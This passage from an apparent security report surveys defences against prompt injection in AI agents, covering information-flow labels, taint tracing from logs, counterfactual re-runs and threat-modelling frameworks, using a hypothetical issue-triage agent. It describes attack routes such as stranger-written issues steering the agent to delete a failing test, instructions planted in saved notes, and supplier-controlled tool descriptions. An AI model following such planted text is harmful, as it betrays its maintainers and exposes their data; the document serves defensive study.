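*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes three situations in which the obvious approach of searching the model's output for pieces of the untrusted text fails. All three could happen to the triage agent.

The model may rewrite the text. For example, a stranger might write "The old installer breaks everything on launch", and the agent might save the note "Start-up crashes usually come from legacy setup files". The two sentences share no words. A translation or summary can also hide the connection.

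The text may also determine what the agent does without appearing in the result. Suppose an issue leads the agent to propose deleting a test that keeps failing. The proposed change only removes lines of the maintainers' own code, so it contains none of the issue's text. This is an implicit flow, like the choice of label in the old triage script, except that the model has no visible `if`.

Or the agent may save the text in its notes and act on it days later, in a run whose log contains no reference to the issue.

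Any of these can happen on any run, so once an attacker's text is in the model's context, everything the model writes has to be treated as attacker-influenceable. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) makes the same argument in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, placing the agent's software and tools inside the trust boundary and the model outside it, because the model reads text that an attacker may have written.

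Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let developers limit which tools the model can call, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are permitted. In one test, a fixed model output contained a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal code executed the call on a mock payment system because the tool existed and the account number was in the right format. Developers can add their own checks if they realise that the model's output needs them.

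Stronger models are also at risk, though less so than weaker ones. In a related test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised call in about 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in about 19%.

### The cautious rule

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) attaches labels to everything an agent handles. A label can be "trusted" or "untrusted", or it can list everyone who may have written the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, it also combines their lists. Each list is an influence set that the software computes while the agent runs.

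The labels follow these rules:

1. Each tool labels the data it returns, either as a whole or field by field.
2. The conversation has the combined labels of all its messages.
3. Whatever the model produces gets the labels of everything the model received, including the tool descriptions.
4. A tool's result gets the combined labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool read. So does anything the tool writes to storage.
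5. Before a tool call with serious consequences, the software checks the label and blocks the call if it isn't trusted.

Costa and colleagues adopt the third rule, the cautious one, because the software can't determine which parts of the input the model used.

The table applies these rules to the triage agent in the public repository, starting with an empty notes file. O stands for outsiders, E for employees who can change the repository and S for the tool's supplier.

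| Point in time | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| First run, at the start | Maintainers' request and instruction file | E |
| First run, after loading the tool | The same, and the tool description | E, S |
| First run, after reading an issue | The same, and the issue | O, E, S |
| First run, output | Reply, new note and proposed fix | O, E, S |
| Second run, before reading any issue | Request, instruction file, tool description and saved note | O, E, S |

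If the starting labels are right and the software labels every flow, the rule never leaves out anyone whose text could have influenced the output. But after one issue it marks everything. The second run is tainted before it reads its first issue, and so is the Friday run that only summarises the notes. If the company enforced the fifth rule against outsiders, the agent couldn't post a comment. If it used the labels only as warnings, every action would have the same warning, and the maintainers couldn't tell risky actions from routine ones.

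*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion" and describes tracking labels through a language model as an open problem. Restarting the agent helps only if nothing tainted survives the restart, but the triage agent's tainted notes do survive it.

A better system layout can slow the spread of labels. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the design of agent systems and measured how much usefulness the systems lost as labels accumulated. System size and the division of tools among agents both made a substantial difference. Some structural features had a correlation with lost usefulness as high as 0.96. No layout prevented the loss completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to remove labels deliberately.

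Costa and colleagues describe a method that estimates which messages influenced a model's response, then has the model write the response again with only those messages in its context. The new response needs only those messages' labels. This is stronger than relying on the estimate alone, because the model can't copy from text that is no longer in its context. An attacker might still affect which messages the method keeps.

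### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, tries to keep untrusted text out of the main conversation. It builds on Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans the work and calls tools, while a second, "quarantined" model reads untrusted content but has no tools.

If the maintainers rebuilt the triage agent this way, and for now trusted the supplier, it could label an issue like this:

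1. The planner has seen only the maintainers' request, the instruction file and the tool descriptions. It calls a tool to fetch the new issue.
2. The software stores the issue in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model which of four labels fits the issue. The software forces that model to answer with one of the four.
4. The planner passes the answer, which is in another variable, to the tool that applies labels.

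FIDES hides a tool's result only if showing it would add a less trusted label to the conversation, so the planner can still read the instruction file directly. It also records the type of each variable's value. A policy might accept an untrusted value in the last step because a stranger could only have picked one of four options, but reject an untrusted sentence. Policies can also set different rules for each of a tool's arguments. For example, a policy can let a stranger supply a message's text but not its recipient.

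The stranger's text therefore still influences the result, but the maintainers know where and how much. The stranger can choose the label but can't make the planner open another file.

This approach works less well when the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same tool calls would complete it whatever the data contained. Copying each new issue into a chat channel is data-independent, but proposing a fix isn't, because the right change depends on the bug. The planner would have to read the variable's contents, and the conversation would then get the stranger's label.

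The hiding moderately reduces performance when the policy checks are off. In that setup, FIDES's extra machinery made it perform 6.3% worse than a basic planner on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and attacks. With suitable policies on, FIDES stopped every attack and completed 8% more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, both now old models. The basic planner did worse because its conversation became tainted sooner, so the policies blocked more of its calls.

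*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL, another system from 2025, uses the same two-model pattern. CaMeL plans without reading outside content. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it on agent benchmarks and found that it stopped all the attacks but reduced task completion by about 20% and used about five times as many tokens. They were comparing it with their own defence, so an independent measurement would be more convincing. Task completion can fall much further when the task depends on instructions in outside content, and CaMeL completed no such tasks in Zhang and Lu's tests.

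FIDES's formal guarantee also leaves out some influence by design. It covers direct data flows, but not what somebody could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, since it would come close to banning any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

*SPA* (2026) covers more of these implicit flows by writing the plan as a program and labelling its branches. Suppose the plan is "if the issue reports a security flaw, alert an engineer". The alert gets the stranger's label even if its wording is fixed, because the stranger's text determined whether the agent sent it.

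### Reconstructing influence from logs

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to find influence in completed agent runs. It reads a log of the agent's prompts, written reasoning, tool calls and memory operations. A policy file lists which tools count as sources, such as one that reads email, and which count as sinks, such as one that sends email.

From the log, NeuroTaint builds a graph of how content moved between steps. When the agent saves something to memory, the software stores the taint labels alongside it, so a note keeps its origin when a later run reads it. For each call to a sink, it then looks for evidence that a source influenced the call:

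1. It looks for a random code that it had added to the source's text during the run.
2. It checks whether the source and the sink share wording.
3. It compares their meaning, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are.
4. It repeats the comparison with the source split into short passages, so that a planted sentence doesn't get lost in a long page.
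5. If it has found nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call with a neutral placeholder in place of the source's text.

The third step could link the note about "legacy setup files" to the issue about the old installer, and the fifth could link an issue to the deleted test.

To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues created TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the scenarios, untrusted content was supposed to influence a sink. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms, for a recall of 93.5% and a precision of 92.1%. A detector based on FIDES detected 108 of them and raised 106 false alarms.

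| Evidence needed to find the influence | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the random code | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Similar meaning in one short passage | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| A changed decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |

These are good results, particularly for changed decisions, but the comparison with FIDES isn't very informative because FIDES is meant to block risky calls, not to work out afterwards which ones an attacker influenced. The baseline also flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. A tool that flagged all 400 scenarios would have found all 200 cases with 50% precision, beating the baseline. The cautious rule may therefore miss far fewer cases than the table suggests.

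Cai and colleagues also wrote the test, and labelled each scenario by what was supposed to happen. This labelling makes recall hard to interpret for models that resist planted instructions. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model. With Claude Opus 4.6, recall fell to 54.7%, partly because the model often ignored the attack, so there was nothing to detect.

Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased several times or stored in memory. On Mem0, a memory system for agents, NeuroTaint found seven out of ten cases. The triage agent's notes are both repeatedly paraphrased and stored in memory, so a report of no attacker influence would be only moderately reassuring.

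The fifth step also has a weakness that the score doesn't reflect. The prompt asks a model to predict what the agent would have done, and the model estimates its own confidence. The model also sees the original history, including the attacker's text, so an attacker could try to influence the verdict.

### Removing an input and trying again

Instead of asking a model to predict what would have happened, the maintainers can run the agent again. He, Zhu and colleagues' system, AttriGuard, does this before each tool call:

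1. The agent proposes a call.
2. The software rewrites the content that came from outside to weaken anything that works as a command, while trying to keep the facts. It makes several versions, some more heavily edited than others.
3. The agent chooses its next action again with the rewritten content. The software keeps its earlier steps the same, so that the two runs don't drift apart for unrelated reasons.
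4. If the agent proposes roughly the same call, the software allows it. If the call disappears or changes substantially, the software treats it as the likely result of an attack.

The comparison has to be approximate because a model may word the same call differently each time.

On two benchmarks with four models, no prepared attack succeeded against AttriGuard. An agent using it completed about 3% fewer tasks than an undefended agent and used about twice as many tokens. He, Zhu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked and could keep adjusting their text. These attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 with AttriGuard, and between 29.5% and 82% of the time with other defences that had done well against prepared attacks.

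A test like this gives good evidence of influence when the action changes. If the triage agent stops proposing a change once the software has weakened the issue, the issue probably caused the proposal. This doesn't show that the stranger is an attacker, because an honest bug report should also change what the agent does.

An unchanged action is much harder to interpret. Suppose a stranger planted an instruction in the notes last week to remove a security check, and repeats it in an issue today. If the maintainers remove only the issue, the agent still follows the note, and if they remove only the note, it follows the issue. Each test suggests that the removed text had no influence, and only removing both would reveal the attack. AttriGuard weakens all outside content together, so it could catch this attack if it treated the notes as outside content. *CausalArmor* (2026) is more likely to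 miss it because it removes one passage at a time and measures the effect on the model's output.

The rewriting can also leave in false facts, such as a stranger's lie that a crash is a duplicate, because they look like information rather than commands. The agent would then close the issue both times, so the test would show no difference even though the lie caused the action.

AttriGuard excludes cases where the user has authorised outside content to fully determine an action. The paper's example is a request to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. Telling the triage agent to "do whatever the issue asks" would be similar.

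Even a perfect test, like a log, covers only the text that the agent received, and the same stranger could write something different tomorrow. The maintainers therefore can't remove outsiders from an influence set just because the agent's action didn't change in the test. To remove them, they need a check that restricts what can get through, such as one that accepts only the four permitted labels.

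### Old flaws with a new source

Model output can also cause ordinary software flaws. Suppose the triage agent's software prompts the model for a command that reproduces a crash, then runs the output in a shell. An ordinary taint analysis might follow the issue text only as far as the model call, because it has no summary of what the model does with its input.

Psalm's *TaintedLlmPrompt* documents a warning about text entering the model. Psalm, which checks PHP code, treats the prompt as a sink and reports any path that carries user-controlled text to it. This warning would be correct for the triage agent but not very useful, since the agent exists to read strangers' text.

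Other tools, such as *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), treat a model's reply as a source and follow it through the program. *TaintP2X* finds these replies using a list of the standard functions for calling models from 49 major providers and 48 commonly used interfaces from third-party libraries. It also uses a language model to recognise functions that developers have written around them. The list of sinks has 236 entries, including functions that run commands, open files or query databases. A language model then removes likely false alarms, such as paths where the program properly checks the reply.

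TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws. In 4,772 public repositories, it reported 101 paths across 75 projects, and 74 of these paths led to functions that run code or commands. Developers had confirmed seven flaws and fixed five of them by the time of publication. Many of the other paths may also be real, but nobody outside the research team has confirmed them.

AgentFuzz, an earlier tool, tries to trigger the flaws it suspects. According to *No Attack Required* (2026), AgentFuzz uses static taint analysis to find paths from sources to sinks, then has a language model write prompts that might make the agent follow them. A successful prompt is stronger evidence than a path found by static analysis alone, but AgentFuzz has to get the agent running first. In He, Wang and colleagues' comparison, it found only seven of the 35 known flaws, partly because it couldn't set up many of the programs automatically.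 AgentFuzz's own evaluation covered 20 applications.

Tools that agents call have the same kinds of flaws. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. In 43 of the vulnerabilities, input that an attacker might control reached a sensitive operation, and 27 of those were command injections. Because the sample includes only reported vulnerabilities, it shows which kinds are common among known flaws but not how many servers are vulnerable.

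One was in Markdownify, which converts web pages to a simple text format. It accepted almost any web address from the model, including addresses on the company's private network. An attacker who could influence the model's choice of address could therefore reach pages that only the server was meant to see. The developers added a check, but a user pointed out that attackers could still bypass it. Of the 41 fixes that Shi and colleagues examined, four left the flaw exploitable.

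Searching only for dangerous operations, or sinks, produces far too many results. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives the example of three agent tools that each run a command. The first runs whatever the agent passes to it, the second replaces the agent's value with a fixed command, and the third checks the value against a list of permitted ones. A search for sinks would flag all three. Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, also starts from sinks, but it records which inputs might reach them, what checks the code contains and whether the path seems to cross a trust boundary.

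It found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations in 67 agent projects, and a possible path from a recognised source for 9,821 of them. In a separate exercise, Cui reproduced 22 behaviours by running the software. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 had protections and didn't qualify as vulnerabilities. The 22 weren't a random sample, so they don't give an error rate for the larger set, but they show that a sensitive operation may not be a vulnerability.

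### Where the labels start

All these methods trace influence from sources that somebody has already classified, by hand or through a default.

| Method | Where untrusted data comes from | What it trusts at the start |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Tool results that have an untrusted label | By default, the system prompt, the user's prompt and the tool descriptions |
| NeuroTaint | Tools listed as sources in the policy file | Results from tools that aren't on the list |
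| AttriGuard | Whatever tools return | The system prompt and the user's prompt |
| TaintP2X | Model replies to prompts that contain web input or function parameters | Replies to prompts fixed in the code |
| AgentSecGraph | Parameters of functions that agents can call, and other sources it recognises | Nothing explicitly, but it can't trace a source it doesn't recognise |

These choices could give the wrong answer for the triage agent. By default, FIDES would label the error-code tool's description as trusted, although the supplier writes it. If the software pasted the issue title into the prompt, as Cline's did, FIDES would also label the stranger's words as trusted, and any label it derived from them could be wrong. Costa and colleagues allow other starting labels, but the maintainers would have to know that this prompt needs one.

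TaintP2X assumes that an attacker can't influence a model's reply if the prompt is fixed in the code, so it ignores such replies. But if the fixed prompt tells the model to fetch and read the latest issue, an attacker could still influence the reply through that issue.

*APPA* (2026) handles missing labels more carefully. The system records an unlabeled tool as an unresolved source and carries that record along with the data. If the maintainers hadn't yet classified the error-code tool, its results would stay marked as unresolved until somebody found out who could write them.

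## Threat modelling methods adapted to AI agents

Tracing tools leave some inputs unclassified, and someone still has to find out who can write them. Since 2025, several organisations have published threat modelling methods for AI agents that could help. The methods differ in how directly they make an analyst ask who can write each input.

### MAESTRO

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published MAESTRO in February 2025. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, calls STRIDE a good starting point but says it lacks categories for threats such as poisoned training data, and doesn't explicitly consider several agents interacting. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers:

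1. foundation models, meaning the language model itself;
2. data operations, such as databases and document stores;
3. agent frameworks, the toolkits that developers build agents with;
4. deployment and infrastructure, meaning the machines and containers;
5. evaluation and observability, which includes tests and logs;
6. security and compliance, which cuts across the other layers;
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, businesses and other agents.

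Each layer has its own list of threats. The analyst assigns the system's parts to layers, goes through each list and then looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks in through a container and plants data in the agent's data store, which poisons the model's next update. The remaining steps are to rank the threats, plan defences and keep monitoring the system.

For the triage agent, layer 2 would lead the maintainers to consider the saved notes, because that layer's threats include tampering with stored data. Layer 5 would lead them to the logs, and layer 4 to the containers and set-up scripts on the build server. The shared store of build files in the Cline case would probably belong in layer 4 too. A team that considered only what the model reads could easily miss all of these.

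Other inputs fit the layers badly. Prompt injection is not in any of the seven threat lists, though Huang discusses it separately as a risk of conversational agents. The closest match for issue text is an entry in layer 3 about how frameworks handle user input. Layer 7 includes misleading descriptions of agents, but not of tools, and the instruction file has no obvious place.

People can also disagree about which MAESTRO layer something belongs in. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) puts an agent's interaction with its tools in layer 4, which Huang had described as the infrastructure that agents run on. If two maintainers split the layers between them, each might assume the other had covered the tools.

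MAESTRO's bigger weakness for this purpose is that none of its steps involves identifying who has write access. The tampering entry prompts the maintainers to consider whether an attacker could modify the notes, and they might say no because only employees and the agent can edit the file. The cross-layer step gives them another chance to notice that issue text ends up in the notes. But the public and private repositories have the same seven layers, so the method doesn't distinguish between them unless somebody adds an attacker model.

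*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) applies MAESTRO to Google's protocol for agents that make payments, and adds definitions of four kinds of attacker, eleven attack surfaces and eighteen capabilities, fourteen of which concern access. The protocol uses digital signatures to protect a purchase, but not the product listings, tool results and messages that shape the purchase before signing. An attacker who can write one of these may get a valid signature on a purchase the user didn't want.

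### Google's risk map for agents

Google's *Focus on Agents* extends the risk map in the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF). It starts from the problem of distinguishing the controlling user's commands from information that may be untrustworthy. It follows content through an agent, from the application that collects it, through the model that plans and the tools and memory that support the model, to the screen that displays the answer.

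The table shows what each method would reveal if the maintainers used it alone. Another analyst might fill in some cells differently.

| Input | MAESTRO | Google's risk map |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text | Loosely, as user input to the framework | Yes, as potentially untrusted context |
| Instruction file | No obvious place | Yes, as system instructions |
| Saved notes | Yes, as stored data | Yes, as memory that may hold malicious data |
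| Tool description | Only if the analyst extends a threat about agents to tools | Yes, as a possible deception by an outside supplier |
| Tool results | Loosely, as an integration risk | Yes, as outside data that feeds into planning |
| Training data | Yes | No |
| Logs | Yes | Only as a safeguard |
| Containers and set-up scripts | Yes | No |

Google's map covers what the model reads during a run much better than MAESTRO, which covers more of the surrounding system. Google's map also comes closer to classifying inputs by who wrote them, since it separates the controlling user from everyone else. But it is unclear who the triage agent's controlling user is, and the supplier and a stranger both fall under "everyone else". The map includes advice to keep system instructions separate from other inputs, but not to check who can edit those instructions.

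### OWASP's guides and MITRE ATLAS

OWASP has published a guide to agent threats that includes a reference architecture, a taxonomy and worked examples. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies that taxonomy to systems with several agents. OWASP also lists the ten most critical risks for agents. The maintainers would check the saved notes after reading the entry on memory and context poisoning, and the tool description after reading the one on supply chains.

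These entries name things that can go wrong but don't show where to look for them in a particular system. The security architect Schneider calls the top ten "a checklist with no map" unless it is paired with a way to trace attacks through the system.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It groups the techniques, which include direct and indirect prompt injection, by the attacker's goal. The maintainers could check the catalogue after a session for known types of attack they had missed, but they would still have to work out which of their own files and messages could carry those attacks.

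Analysts can combine these methods. MAESTRO's *Overview*, from a playbook based on OWASP's guide, presents its layers as a complement to OWASP's threats. MAESTRO's *Quickstart* allots 30 minutes to a basic threat model, including five for trust boundaries. In that time an analyst could look up who can open an issue, but probably wouldn't discover that strangers can influence the Friday run.

### Two short screening rules

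Some teams won't do even 30 minutes of threat modelling, and for them there are simpler rules. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to send data out.

An attacker who can write untrusted content that an AI agent reads may be able to make the agent find private data and send it to them.

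Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The last property is broader than Willison's, because it also covers an agent that can delete files but can't send anything out.

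Both rules are quick to apply and don't depend on predicting how an attacker will word an instruction. But the analyst has to know already whether any of the agent's inputs are untrustworthy. Suppose the Friday run, which reads only the saved notes, can also read the company's private code and send email. It has all three properties, because the notes' influence set includes outsiders, but the maintainers might count only two because the run never opens an issue.

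Counting by session makes this mistake easier to make. Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context window, so the Friday run counts as new even though its notes come from earlier sessions.

One of Meta's examples comes close to classifying inputs by who can write them. An internal coding agent can access and change company systems, so its developers use "author-lineage" to filter untrustworthy data out of every source. People can review anything the filter wrongly blocks. With the triage agent, the filter might let the notes through if it counted the agent as their author.

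Another example is an email assistant that reads only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. This keeps out spam, but a friend can forward a stranger's message. Meta cautions that its rule supplements other protections, and that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Tracing an attack through the whole agent

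Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, argues that a STRIDE review can pass every part of an agent and still miss an attack that uses all of them. His example is an attack like EchoLeak, in which each part of the agent has its own safeguards and works as designed.

The triage agent could pass the same sort of review. GitHub requires an account to open an issue, and only employees and the agent can edit the notes. The supplier's tool is on the approved list, and the Friday run reads nothing from outside the repository. A stranger's instruction could still get from an issue into the notes, and then into the Friday run.

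*Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors computer networks, similarly claims that STRIDE, PASTA and OWASP's lists can't be used to trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools. It bases this claim on a review of earlier work, not on a test comparing the methods.

Schneider's remedy is to trace whole scenarios. His method has eight steps, and the first three matter most for finding inputs:

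1. Sort the system's parts into five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and messages between agents.
2. In each zone, list every channel through which an attacker could introduce malicious content, including tool results and retrieved documents.
3. For each of these entry points, invent a concrete attack and follow it through all five zones. At every stage, ask what could go wrong, what would prevent it and what would happen if that protection failed.

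In the later steps, the analyst turns the worst scenarios into attack trees, labels the nodes with OWASP's risks, chooses defences and tries to break them. Schneider uses Willison's trifecta and MAESTRO's layers as checks at the end.

In the second step, the analyst asks almost directly who can write each input. In the third, the analyst would probably find the Friday run, because anyone who followed a stranger's text into the notes would naturally ask what reads the notes next. Schneider's checklist for boundaries between zones includes whether unchecked tool output can get into memory and whether each saved memory has a record of its origin.

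He also suggests writing "evil user stories", which state what an attacker wants and why. One for the triage agent might be "As the tool's supplier, I want the agent to send me every issue it reads, so that I learn about security flaws first." This could lead the maintainers to examine the tool's description, which the supplier writes.

The method may still miss a file if nobody thinks of an attack that passes through it. An influence-set calculation covers every flow on the list, but it doesn't show what harm an attacker could do. It seems sensible to do the calculation first and then trace scenarios from the inputs it marks.

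### What STRIDE can find

Defenders of STRIDE can reply that the problem comes from reviewing each component separately. With STRIDE-per-interaction, an analyst can trace the same attack by treating the model's output as untrusted.

| Interaction | STRIDE threat | What the analyst would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger sends an issue to the agent | Elevation of privilege | The text may steer the model |
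| Agent writes to the notes | Tampering | The agent may save the stranger's instructions |
| Friday run reads the notes | Elevation of privilege | The run may follow those instructions |
| Friday run sends an email | Information disclosure | The email may contain private data |

If the analyst trusted the agent, the trail would end at the second row, because a trusted program would be writing to its own file. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) includes a similar precaution. The analyst maps the data flows from where data enters to where the model uses it, marks "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" along the way and looks for STRIDE threats at each boundary.

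Schneider largely accepts this reply. He says an attack like EchoLeak no longer looks compliant when an analyst applies STRIDE to the whole attack path, and he presents his method as an addition to traditional threat modelling. The disagreement is therefore more about how analysts use STRIDE than about what they can find with it.

However, an analyst who closely followed the standard per-interaction guidance might omit the first row of the table, because the guidance points to spoofing and repudiation there. Tuma and Scandariato's students missed many threats with this version, so we have little reason to expect a typical team to find the whole path.

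### An audit of agent source code

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, used STRIDE to look for flaws in the code of OpenClaw, which runs AI agents on people's own computers. They identified three main trust boundaries: where the user's input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to its tools and skills, and where it contacts outside services. At each one they asked:

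- What attacker-controlled data crosses here?
- What privileged operation follows?
- Which part of the program sits between the two?

The researchers arrived at five categories of flaw, covering prompts, tools, isolation, network traffic and authorisation. They left out repudiation and most denial of service, which they considered unsuitable for a source code audit.

Zhang and colleagues then wrote search rules for two code-analysis tools, CodeQL and the pattern matcher Semgrep. OpenClaw's developers published 602 security advisories between late January and mid-May 2026, and 446 of them came with vulnerable code that the tools could scan. The researchers based their rules on the 229 of these from before April and tested the rules on the other 217.

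| Tool | Found with standard rules | Found with the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

The improvement is large, and it held up on flaws that the researchers hadn't seen when they wrote the rules. But they counted a flaw as found if the tool flagged anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix that flaw, so a rule that raises many alerts can score well partly by luck.

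The new rules raise many alerts. On the full OpenClaw code from June, Semgrep produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 from each tool and judged that only three in each set matched the flaw the rule described, a precision of 12%. The sample is small, but at that rate a developer would have to read about eight alerts to find one match.

Many of the false alarms came from guessing who controlled the data. Most of the rules identify attacker-controlled input by variable name, and one looks for names containing words such as "user", "external" or "filename". In the real code, variables with names like these often held settings that the computer's owner had chosen. The researchers were right to ask who controls the data at each trust boundary, but their rules could not determine this. They suggest watching the agent run to see where values come from, since the source code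 may not show whether an attacker controls a web address.

The advisories also covered an input that is easy to overlook, the name of the user's working folder. OpenClaw put this name into the system prompt, and a folder name can contain hidden characters and instructions. If the triage agent's software did the same with folder names in a proposed change, a stranger could write part of the agent's prompt by naming a folder.

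We can't tell how much STRIDE contributed to these results, because Zhang and colleagues based each rule on at least one earlier advisory and didn't test rules written from the same advisories without STRIDE.

### Evidence that one method finds more

Nobody seems to have given two of these methods to comparable teams and counted the attacker-influenceable inputs each team found. The nearest evidence is a comparison of threats, in which Aviv and colleagues compared their catalogue of 48 threats with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to write threat models. Such a comparison can show where two lists differ, but it can't reveal threats missing from both. It also doesn't measure how many inputs each method finds, because several threats may involve the same input.

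Leath and Huang added MAESTRO to TITO, a program that scans code for threats. They say TITO used to flag a suspicious database query without tracing its contents back through a model to a user. With MAESTRO, it could trace that path. On a sample agent with five tools, it mapped 169 data flows and reported nine threats.

This account of how the layers can help is plausible, but it comes from the people who made the scanner and the framework, and they give no before-and-after count. The attack path they describe in most detail begins with the user's own message. Their sample agent could also browse the web, so anyone who controlled a page it visited could have written to its context.

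### Tools added while the agent is running

A threat model can go out of date as soon as an agent gets a new tool. Leath and Huang's scanner deals with part of this problem by comparing the code before and after each proposed change. If a proposed change added a second lookup tool to the triage agent's code, the scanner would report the new threats before the maintainers accepted the change.

TITO currently analyses only code, so it would miss a tool that reached the agent some other way. For example, if the agent asks the supplier's server for a list of tools at the start of each run, the supplier could add one overnight, and the new tool's description would enter the context without any change to the company's code. Leath and Huang would like to add alerts for changes in an agent's registered tools.

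Meta proposes that tool calls declare which of the three properties they involve, so that the software can allow the call, block it or ask for approval while the agent is running. But if the tool's supplier writes the declaration, a malicious supplier could falsely claim that the tool returns only trustworthy data, so the maintainers would need to treat the declaration as another input that the supplier controls.

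Google recommends giving an agent as few tools as possible and adjusting its permissions to each request. This limits what a new tool can do, but doesn't show who writes the tool's description or results. Schneider's attack trees include a tool description that changes after approval as one way malicious instructions can reach the agent. An analyst who followed his method would therefore consider such a change in advance, but wouldn't know when one had happened.

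The maintainers could have the software withhold from the model any tool that isn't in their table of inputs and writers. Someone would then have to look up who supplies the tool, and whose data it returns, before the model read its description. This would be a nuisance for an agent meant to discover tools by itself, but the triage agent needs only one tool.
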